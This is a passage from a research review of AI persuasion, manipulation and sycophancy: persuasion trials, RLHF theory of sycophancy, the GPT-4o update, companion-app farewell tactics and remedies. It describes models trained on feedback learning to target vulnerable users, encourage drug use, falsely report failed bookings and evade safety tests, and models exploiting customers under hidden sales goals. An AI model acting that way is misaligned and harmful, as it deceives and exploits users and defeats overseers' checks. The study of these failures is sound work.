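The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned the model's way moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. Someone who began at 60, for example, would have to reach 80. They counted a belief as flipped if someone who began on the other side crossed the midpoint. These cut-offs are fairly crude, since moving from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but moving from 95 to 55 doesn't.

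Participants could then act on their view by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. They could also use bonus money to donate to a campaign, invest in their chosen strategy or try a supplement. The campaigns and products were fictitious, but participants didn't learn this until afterwards. The table gives the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the counts in the paper.

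| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Static cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
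| Finance: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: spent bonus on trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The model had its largest effects in finance. Under explicit steering, the share of people whose beliefs strengthened rose about threefold, from 17% to 49%. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 4.76, which is larger because odds compare the people who had an outcome with those who didn't. Conversations also had significantly more effect than cards on policy beliefs and petitions, but not on donations.

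On health topics, the model was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs when it was given only a goal. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health may have made it repetitive, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less helpful there. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive.

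Results from one country didn't carry over well to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were more likely to sign, ask for advice or give up money, even though their beliefs strengthened less often.

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model search every reply in the policy studies for the eight cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. In separate tests with simulated users, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%. They may have been higher because simulated users behave differently, or because the researchers could push the model harder when no real person was reading. When the researchers told the model only to help a simulated user decide, the rate was 1.9%, so having a side to argue for seems to increase manipulation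 even without an instruction to manipulate.

Explicit steering produced more than three times as many manipulative replies in the policy studies, but no significant difference in any of the four outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity doesn't consistently predict efficacy.

The evidence for this is narrower than the size of the project suggests, because the studies didn't measure propensity in finance or health. In those two domains, explicit steering did have a significantly larger effect on three of the eight outcomes. Its effect was also at least slightly larger on all twelve outcomes in the table, though these aren't independent results because the same people contributed to several rows. The studies show that counting cues is a poor way to estimate how many people's minds a model will change, but they don't show that the cues have no effect.

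The effects may also differ from cue to cue. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to in conversations where it turned them against an out-group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations. The model may, for example, have appealed to guilt because a person was already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

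### What changes people's minds

If Gemini 3 Pro changed people's minds mostly without manipulative cues, research on political persuasion suggests that it did so by giving them information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the factual richness of the replies mattered more than personalisation or model size. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a static message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of their effect remained a month later.

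The 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In one experiment on UK policy questions, conversations with elite competitive debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and conversations with AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The debaters had chosen the issues, had been paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI also outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person, and canvassers increased them by about 7 pence.

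The advantage seems to come from how much the AI can write. It averaged 294 words per message, while the debaters averaged 54 and took a minute and a half to write them. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Most of the persuasive effect faded, falling from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

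These results make it hard to treat effectiveness as a sign of manipulation, because people normally consider supplying relevant facts to be rational persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and says that manipulation avoids this process by deceiving them. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could inspect the AI's claims but couldn't tell which were false. An assessor using Simon's distinction would therefore have to check the claims, since neither the change in opinion nor the participants' impressions would show whether the AI had deceived them.

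It also matters why a large number of claims is persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible explanations, which their data can't separate. Each claim might add a little to the case, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The last looks most like manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, because it exploits a mental shortcut, but any of the three could be manipulation under Klenk's account.

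### What the trials show about covertness

Several philosophers and alignment researchers define manipulation as covert influence. In the best test so far, covert persuasion by a chatbot changed people's views far less than open persuasion did, although one might expect covert influence to be especially powerful because people can't defend themselves against it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point,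 and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. This fits with Tadepalli's argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the persuasive power AI shows in studies hasn't appeared in real-world use.

But the experiment doesn't show that hiding an influence makes it weaker. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, which may have happened rarely with someone who mostly wanted recipes. The open conversation was about the policy from the start, and it came at the end of the experiment, so its effect presumably had less time to fade. To isolate the effect of covertness, researchers would have to give two groups the same arguments equally often and tell only one group what the chatbot was trying to do. An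 exercise coach also has far more opportunities to influence users than the covert chatbot did, since nearly every conversation with it is about training.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that test. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. After the third reply, about half saw a warning, together with labels that identified the model's tactics and explained its aim. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the model's aim without the warning and labels and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. This suggests the influence depended largely on people not recognising the model's tactics and aim. However, the warning also said the chatbot could be manipulative, which might make people distrust good advice too, and the experiment had no honest chatbot to test this.

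What people learn about an influence seems to matter a great deal. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, although most participants believed the labels. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more easily persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine.

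Telling people they are talking to a machine may not protect them, and may even make them less guarded, while telling them the machine's aim and tactics may help a lot. This supports Klenk's complaint that the hidden-influence account needs to specify what is hidden. If the account is meant to identify influence that people would resist if they understood it, the aim and tactics are better candidates for what is hidden than the speaker's identity.

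None of these trials can settle whether manipulation has to be covert, because that depends on which influences are objectionable, and an influence can be objectionable without being effective. The covert chatbot moved opinion by one point, but it was still working against its users' views without telling them. On the hidden-influence account, this could count as manipulation if the chatbot also exploited a weakness in how users decide. The 2021 alignment definition could cover only the few users who changed their minds.

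### Klenk's objection to text classifiers

Every propensity score assumes that someone can recognise manipulation by reading. Klenk doubts this. He thinks the words in a message, such as his example "you promised to give it to me!", probably have no inherent connection to whether it is manipulative, because that depends on where the message came from, including the intention behind it. If he is right, a classifier trained on examples of manipulative text will make mistakes however many examples it has, unless it also receives information about context and motive.

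Some evidence suggests that the text of a reply isn't enough to identify the manipulation tactics in it. Two of the DISARM researchers labelled the tactics in 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). The researchers therefore had the manipulative model plan each tactic before it wrote, and took the labels from the plan instead of from the text.

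Akbulut and colleagues had more success, but only with easy cases. Their AI judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples that outside experts had labelled. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with labels from non-experts only 57.3% of the time. Experts who reviewed a few of these replies agreed slightly more with the AI judge than with the non-experts, but their agreement with either was close to chance.

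These results suggest that Klenk's claim is too strong. If the words had no connection with manipulation, nobody could have reached 94.8% on the clear cases. Disagreement about hard cases could also come from vague definitions rather than missing information about motives. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, include "excessive" fear in their definition of a fear appeal, and two people who know exactly why a message was written could still disagree about what is excessive. But Klenk is right about the cases that matter most for a product like the exercise coach, whose replies are friendly and contain no obvious threats or lies.

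Tests with people answer only part of the objection. They let the assessor see the whole conversation and measure a message's effect instead of guessing it. But neither the wording of a message nor its effect on someone shows where the influence came from. The researchers in the Gemini studies knew that the model had a covert goal because they had written it, but nobody wrote such a goal for the exercise coach. A trial might show that the coach's praise leads more injured people to exercise, and the assessor would still not know whether the coach praises them because its training rewarded praise.

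## Finding the cause: training, product design and commercial motive

To find out why an AI exercise coach praises injured people's plans, alignment researchers would usually start with its training. Ethicists more often look at how the company designs its product and makes money.

### How ratings can reward agreement

A model may learn to manipulate people by imitating manipulative text. It may also learn to do so because raters prefer being agreed with to being corrected, or because it can get a better rating by influencing the rater, for instance by making them believe something false.

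Raters do seem to like agreement. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which human raters preferred sycophantic replies to correct ones at significant rates. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what such a preference does to a model. They use an idealised picture of training:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

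The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose that before training the coach endorses a risky plan in half its replies and corrects it in the other half, and that every endorsement scores one point more than every correction. If β is 1, training makes endorsements 2.72 times as likely as corrections, which raises their share from 50% to 73%. If β is 2, their share rises to 88%, and in both cases the increase can happen without anyone at the company wanting flattery.

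More generally, Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases sycophancy exactly when agreement is positively correlated with e^(β × reward) across the replies the model would give before training, where β is how strongly training optimizes for reward. When β is small, training increases sycophancy if agreeing replies earn a higher reward on average than correcting ones.

Average scores can mislead when training pushes harder toward high-scoring replies. Suppose every correction scores 2, nine in ten endorsements score 1, and one in ten is flattery that scores 5. Endorsements average only 1.4, and gentle training (β = 0.1) makes them slightly rarer, at 49% of replies. But with β = 1 their share rises to 70%, because stronger training heavily favors the few that score 5. A developer who checked only average scores would expect training to reduce flattery.

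The theory also implies that training has little to amplify if the model almost never endorsed the user's false belief before training. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps between replies that agreed with the user and replies that corrected them were common, and changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. However, they measured only agreement with false beliefs, not omissions like the coach's.

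*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* goes further, arguing that no amount of preference data can remove the problem because a choice between two replies can't fully express what the rater values. That seems too strong, since the same training method can make praise rarer if raters know enough about knee injuries to score warnings above praise.

### An experiment with vulnerable users

Agreeing with users is a fairly mild way for a model to earn good ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' ratings could teach a model worse ways to earn them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and behaved well in most of their tests.

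In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model estimated how each user would rate the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up feedback and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down feedback. They trained the model on these examples and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. The experiments covered four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in total.

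| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes a harmful temptation, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To say that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
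| Politics | A user's question reveals their political views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Williams and colleagues call it feedback gaming, which means winning good ratings by influencing the rater instead of doing the task well. They avoid the stronger word "tampering" because the model mostly exploited users' existing preferences rather than giving them new values. The advice setting comes closest to changing the rater, because the model gained by changing what users did. Users who tried the harmful thing enjoyed it in the short term and then gave higher ratings.

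In these first tests, every user gave ratings that the model could exploit. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. The model saw notes about each user, written as if from earlier sessions, and those for vulnerable users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. In one example, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked a model trained with 10% vulnerable users whether to take some to get through work. The model told him to take it when the notes described him as dependent on its guidance, and urged him not to when they described him as open to other ways of coping.

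The model learned to target vulnerable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one version, half the users were vulnerable, and the only sign of this was that they liked red instead of blue. The model learned to target people who liked red. In another version, there were no notes and the opening messages were identical, so the model had to infer from the conversation who was vulnerable. It behaved harmfully with 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

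### Why it pays to single out 2% of users

To see why a model would learn this, suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and frank advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and frank advice 8.

| What the model does | Vulnerable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is frank with everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
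| Encourages only vulnerable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting gains 5 points from each vulnerable user, but only 2% of users are vulnerable, so it raises the average by just 0.1 points. Training still reinforces targeting if the model encourages a vulnerable user even occasionally, because this kind of training selects individual conversations. Out of 1,600 conversations, about 32 would be with vulnerable users, while 100 would become thumbs-up examples and 100 thumbs-down examples. Encouraging a vulnerable user scores 9, which beats every 8 and so becomes a thumbs-up example, while being frank with one scores 4 and becomes a thumbs-down example.

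The model also has to recognise vulnerable users. With the same ratings, encouraging someone who isn't vulnerable loses 6 points and encouraging someone who is gains 5, so encouragement raises the expected rating only if the user is more than about 55% likely to be vulnerable. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a clue has to be about 59 times as common among them as among everyone else to reach that threshold. Notes that describe someone as gullible could easily be that informative, but an ordinary message about a sore knee probably isn't. If half of users are vulnerable, as in the experiment with identical openings, the clue need only be 1.2 times as common. The 2% result therefore depends on the model having good information about each user, so it is more worrying for assistants that remember people than for those that don't.

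### What the tests and safeguards missed

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two standard sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on vulnerable users, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference from the original. General tests don't describe a vulnerable user, so they don't prompt the model to behave differently.

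Two safeguards also failed to fully prevent the harmful behaviour. Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce it in the therapy setting but improved the models' test scores. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

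The model's written reasoning wasn't much help either. When Williams and colleagues asked it to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, although they had not trained it on such reasoning. It occasionally wrote about exploiting a user's weaknesses, but they don't treat this as proof of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's reply.

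The experiment shows that an assistant can learn in training to find vulnerable users, but it doesn't measure how common such users are, because the researchers wrote the vulnerability into the simulation. For example, they told the rating model that vulnerable users wanted support for their decision to overspend. In the booking setting, they also told the assistant that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one, which comes close to hinting that it should hide errors. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic and say they wanted to show what could happen rather than how often it does.

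They found similar results with three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but all of these are small and old by the standards of late 2026. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions. That supports the general mechanism but not the result about targeting, because a model usually knows nothing about a paid rater and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Shapira and colleagues' theory has since explained why models come to agree with users more during training, but it doesn't cover targeting particular users either.

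### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's failed update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of something similar in a real product. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May. Besides the reward for users' thumbs-up clicks, the update had included fresher data and better use of the assistant's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory does so in general.

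OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they weren't explicitly checking for sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

Those signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had both trained and judged the update partly by users' approval, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to pass. In the simulated experiment, tests missed the behaviour because they didn't include the users who triggered it. At OpenAI the behaviour was widespread, so a simple test for sycophancy might well have caught it.

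Within days of the launch, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version over about 24 hours. It said it would add sycophancy tests before release, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user data looks good, and try some updates on volunteers first. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when collecting feedback.

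The episode supports the view that ratings from real users can make an assistant more sycophantic. It isn't conclusive, because the explanation is the company's own early assessment, and neither account describes retraining the update without the new signal to see whether the flattery went away. Neither account discusses revenue, so they don't show whether the company had a commercial reason to give users' approval so much weight.

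### Why users are open to influence

Training explains why an assistant might praise people, but not why the praise works. The chapter on influence by Gabriel and colleagues describes mechanisms that could give an assistant power over its users:

- **Perceived trustworthiness and knowledge.** People more readily believe speakers who seem honest and expert, and an assistant that writes fluently about anything may seem to know more than it does.
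- **Personalisation.** Replies that draw on what a user has disclosed are more useful, which can make the user trust the assistant more.
- **Vulnerability.** An assistant could exploit anxiety, low self-esteem or a lack of money.
- **False information.** Language models make plausible false statements, which can support a misleading argument.
- **Selective transparency.** A fitness assistant might truthfully say that it aims to improve users' health without saying that it also aims to keep them engaged.
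- **Emotional pressure.** This includes guilt-tripping and playing on fears, but also flattery.

Gabriel and colleagues present these as ways assistants could "in theory" influence people, and much of the evidence they cite comes from studies of people influencing each other. Most of the mechanisms would also affect ratings. An injured user who overestimates what the coach knows may give its praise a thumbs-up they wouldn't give a stranger at the gym. Training then rewards the coach for advice the user couldn't judge.

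Personalisation also supplies the information needed to target manipulation at individuals. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for personalisation, warns that a model with information about someone's biases and emotional weaknesses could choose the appeals most likely to overcome their resistance. It adds that such a model might gradually shift what people want in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve their wishes.

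A company can strengthen several of these mechanisms by making an assistant seem human. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish anthropomorphism, people's tendency to see human qualities in things, from anthropomorphic design, the deliberate addition of cues such as a name, a voice or emotional language. They suggest that fluent language gives the impression of a mind much as two dots and a line give the impression of a face, and that knowing one is talking to a machine may not prevent this.

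In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, a short discussion paper with no experiment, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) argue that design can mislead people without anyone intending it. Designers aim for ordinary goals such as friendliness and ease of use, but the features that make a chatbot pleasant also make it easy to forget what it is. They take the term "banal deception" from the media scholar Simone Natale, who holds that users take part in their own deception. The idea describes the exercise coach fairly well, since nobody designed it to mislead. But it can also shift responsibility onto the injured user, who chose neither the friendly tone nor the reward. Narwane and colleagues acknowledge that calling users complicit may seem harsh, and hope that recognising their part will help users resist.

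### Money from engagement

Many companies earn more when people use their products for longer, which gives them a reason to keep features that hold users' attention. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for the effects of this incentive in apps that offer an artificial friend or partner, focusing on the moment when a user says goodbye. Across three collections of chats, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

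The study tested six popular chatbot apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people read 200 replies from each app and looked for six tactics, including attempts to make the user feel guilty about leaving early, hints that the user would miss something, and claims that the chatbot would suffer.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
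|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The researchers included Flourish as a contrast. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose besides profit.

They then tested whether the tactics work. After 1,161 people had chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye, it replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages. After the polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to add one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

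Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment or guilt, explained the extra engagement. Among 250 people who replied after a manipulative message, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Anyone measuring only time spent would have counted all of this as success. In a further experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to leave the app for good and criticise it to others, so using them may not be profitable in the long run.

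De Freitas and colleagues infer that an app's behaviour depends partly on whether the company designed it for wellness or for keeping users. That is plausible, but Flourish is a single app, and it differs from the others in purpose and audience as well as legal form. The commercial apps also differ from one another. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed advertisements, yet Chai manipulated users less than a quarter as often as the other two. The study doesn't show how the apps came to manipulate users. Companies might have asked for this behaviour or rewarded it, but when a character grabs the user's arm to stop them leaving, the model could also be imitating romantic fiction.

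A commercial aim can affect an assistant without any new training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended without a sales goal, then told it to get the customer to take the other one. In one example, a customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

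Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal. To see whether they exploited weaknesses, Jiang and colleagues compared customers who disclosed a problem with customers who said the opposite, such as that money was no issue. Among the nine open-source models, the goal made replies use the customer's situation as leverage more often. This increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money, and 6.7 points larger for anxious ones. But the models took less advantage of customers who admitted knowing little than of those who claimed to know a lot, and whether customers had anybody to talk to made no difference.

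The basic instruction specified only which option to promote, not how to use the customer's feelings or finances, so the model presumably learned its methods for pursuing the company's goal in earlier training. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception and pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under every version of the instruction. This suggests that developers can train a model to resist such instructions, and that a company's motive alone isn't enough to produce the behaviour.

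### Rival explanations or one chain

The explanations can all apply to the same case. A company wants people to keep using its coach, so it uses ratings and time spent as training rewards. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, and the praise scores highly because users trust the coach and like hearing that their plan is good. Gabriel and colleagues list a badly specified objective, personalisation that builds trust, and design for engagement as possible causes of manipulation. An alignment researcher's causal influence diagram would show the path from reply to reward, but not why the company chose that reward.

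Parts of this chain can also operate alone. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, biased ratings are enough to produce the behavior, whatever the company wants. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a sentence in the instructions produced it without any new reward. Finding one cause in a particular product therefore doesn't rule out or imply the others, and an assessor has to see what happens when the company changes one thing at a time.

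| Test of the exercise coach | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The model already flatters people before any training on ratings | It partly imitates its training text |
| Flattery falls when the company stops rewarding thumbs-up clicks | Users' liking for agreement contributes |
| Flattery falls when the company stops rewarding time spent | The reward for engagement contributes |
| Flattery falls when the company deletes a sales goal from the instructions, without retraining | The instructions contribute |

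A negative result would be harder to interpret, because if thumbs-up clicks and time spent each reward praise strongly enough, removing either one may change very little. The company would then have to train a version with neither. OpenAI's account suggests that several changes can also produce flattery together even when each looks harmless separately.

A non-profit assistant trained on ratings would probably still flatter people. The mathematics of the training is the same whoever owns the model, and a non-profit's users may like praise as much as anyone else's. It might flatter them less, though, because an organisation that doesn't depend on engagement has less to lose by dropping a reward that turns out to favour praise. Flourish can't settle the question, since it isn't a non-profit and the farewell study doesn't establish whether Flourish's developers trained it on ratings.

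In a better test, a non-profit and a company would first train the same model on the same users' ratings, and then each would choose its own rewards after seeing the results. If both assistants flattered people equally at first but only the company's continued to, the ratings would explain how the flattery arose and the commercial motive why it continued. For the exercise coach, the nearest available evidence is probably the company's records, which might show whether anyone noticed that the ratings favoured praise, and whether the company kept using them because people stayed longer.

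## Choosing remedies for models and products

A company that finds out why its exercise coach praises injured people's plans can retrain the coach, redesign the product around it, or let someone outside the company supply what the coach leaves out. Each remedy addresses a different step in how the reward leads to bad advice for a user with an injured knee, so one remedy can work as intended and still leave the user badly advised.

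### Changing what training rewards

Carroll and colleagues distinguish between removing an incentive to influence people and hiding it. Developers can remove the incentive by limiting what the system can do to people, or by heavily penalising influence. Neither suits a coach, which has to influence people to do its job. To hide the incentive, developers let the system influence users but calculate its reward with a deliberately inaccurate causal model, in which the system's outputs don't change some part of the user's state. Farquhar and colleagues' method does this by scoring a system as if people's preferences had developed without it.

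The coach's developers could choose the user's confidence as the part to protect. The coach would then gain nothing by using praise to make an injured user bolder, but it would also gain nothing by reassuring a healthy beginner who is afraid to run. The method fails if the developers protect the wrong thing. If users rate praise highly because it is pleasant, and not because it makes them confident, the coach will keep praising risky plans after retraining.

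The period over which training counts rewards also matters. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender can't addict anyone in a single step, but may do so over many. Suppose a frank warning earns the coach 7 points today and praise earns 6. The user comes back tomorrow if praised, which earns another 5 points, but stays at home and rests if warned. Training favours the warning if it counts only today's points, but favours praise by 11 points to 7 if it counts both days.

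*MONA* (2025) proposes training of the second kind, with an addition to stop the system from becoming short-sighted. An overseer scores each action partly by how useful it seems likely to be in the long run, and the system never receives the real later results as reward. For example, a physiotherapist scoring the coach's advice might approve of a week's rest because it should help the user run in the spring. However, the coach can't learn anything the physiotherapist doesn't foresee. The method also doesn't stop the system from learning to praise users when praise raises its score immediately, as it probably does with thumbs-up ratings.

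To address that problem, the company could have someone other than the user rate the coach's replies. If a sports doctor scores them without seeing how users react, the coach is no longer rewarded for pleasing the user. But hiring doctors costs more than collecting clicks, and a doctor who reads only transcripts won't learn that users found a warning confusing. The coach may also learn to impress the doctor. Klenk doubts that human raters are good at spotting manipulation, and notes that their judgements of it sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions.

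Another AI system could help the raters, an approach called scalable oversight. Tarsney cites a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which language models found flaws in summaries, including summaries that people had written to be misleading. A helper could point out that a reply never mentions the knee. But it might overlook the same things as the coach, particularly if the company built both from the same base model. The company could check whether the helper is useful by planting replies with known omissions and counting how many omissions the raters catch with and without it.

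### Training against sycophancy

Developers can train a model specifically not to flatter or give in, instead of changing the reward for everything. Anthropic did this after studying how people ask its assistant, Claude, for personal guidance. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the study's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then added training data on relationship guidance. Its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often on that subject as Opus 4.6, and also improved on other subjects.

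This is encouraging evidence, from a widely used product, that such training carries over to new situations. But the two models presumably differed in other ways, so the new data may not explain the whole improvement. The study's automatic judge also gave credit for pushing back and for maintaining a position when challenged, and a model that had simply become stubborn could do well on both.

Suppressing sycophancy risks making a model stubborn. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether four small open models could resist pressure and still learn from evidence. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When a model answered wrongly, it received a reference note with relevant evidence. The model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

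The researchers trained four models on pairs of replies, making the better reply in each pair more likely. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure reduced how often it gave in by 26 to 42 percentage points, depending on the dataset. But on a set of fact-checking questions, it became 49 to 54 points less likely to correct a mistake when shown evidence. Three of the four models had this kind of trade-off on three of four datasets. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, rarely gave in before training, and the training made it give in more often on every dataset.

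Training for both skills at once helped but didn't solve the problem. A trade-off remained on one dataset for two of the models, on two datasets for a third, and on three for Qwen. Even before training, all four models were less likely to accept evidence when the user presented it as their own opinion. A coach with this fault might keep telling a user to rest after the user has correctly explained why their knee is now safe to run on.

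Balanced examples are one precaution. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) pairs each question with a user who is wrong and a user who is right, so that a model can't succeed by always disagreeing. For the coach, half the examples could involve injured users and half healthy users with equally ambitious plans. If the retrained coach starts telling healthy users to rest, the training has overcorrected.

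*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) includes a check for this kind of over-correction. On 1,000 questions that models had got wrong, a user tentatively suggested the right answer. Models trained with the paper's method accepted it 65% to 80% of the time. This shows that they could still change their answers, but the user gave no evidence, so some of these acceptances could themselves be sycophantic. Ma and colleagues' reference notes are a better test.

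How well any remedy works also depends on what the model knows. Even a frank AI coach won't warn a user against running on an injured knee if it doesn't know that running can damage it. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that the best single mitigation reduced sycophancy by 16 to 18 points in a GPT model, 23 to 28 in a Llama model and 27 to 34 in a Qwen model. In models with weaker language skills, gaps in competence limited further improvement.

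Changing the ratings may also come too late in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang and Zehr (2026) ran three sycophancy tests at each major stage of training for three open models. Sycophancy was usually well established before the stage that uses preferences between replies, so they recommend starting with the choice of training text and example conversations. This fits Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which ratings amplify any agreement already present. The coach's ratings could still contribute to its sycophancy, because the open models' training may have rewarded agreement much less than thumbs-up clicks do.

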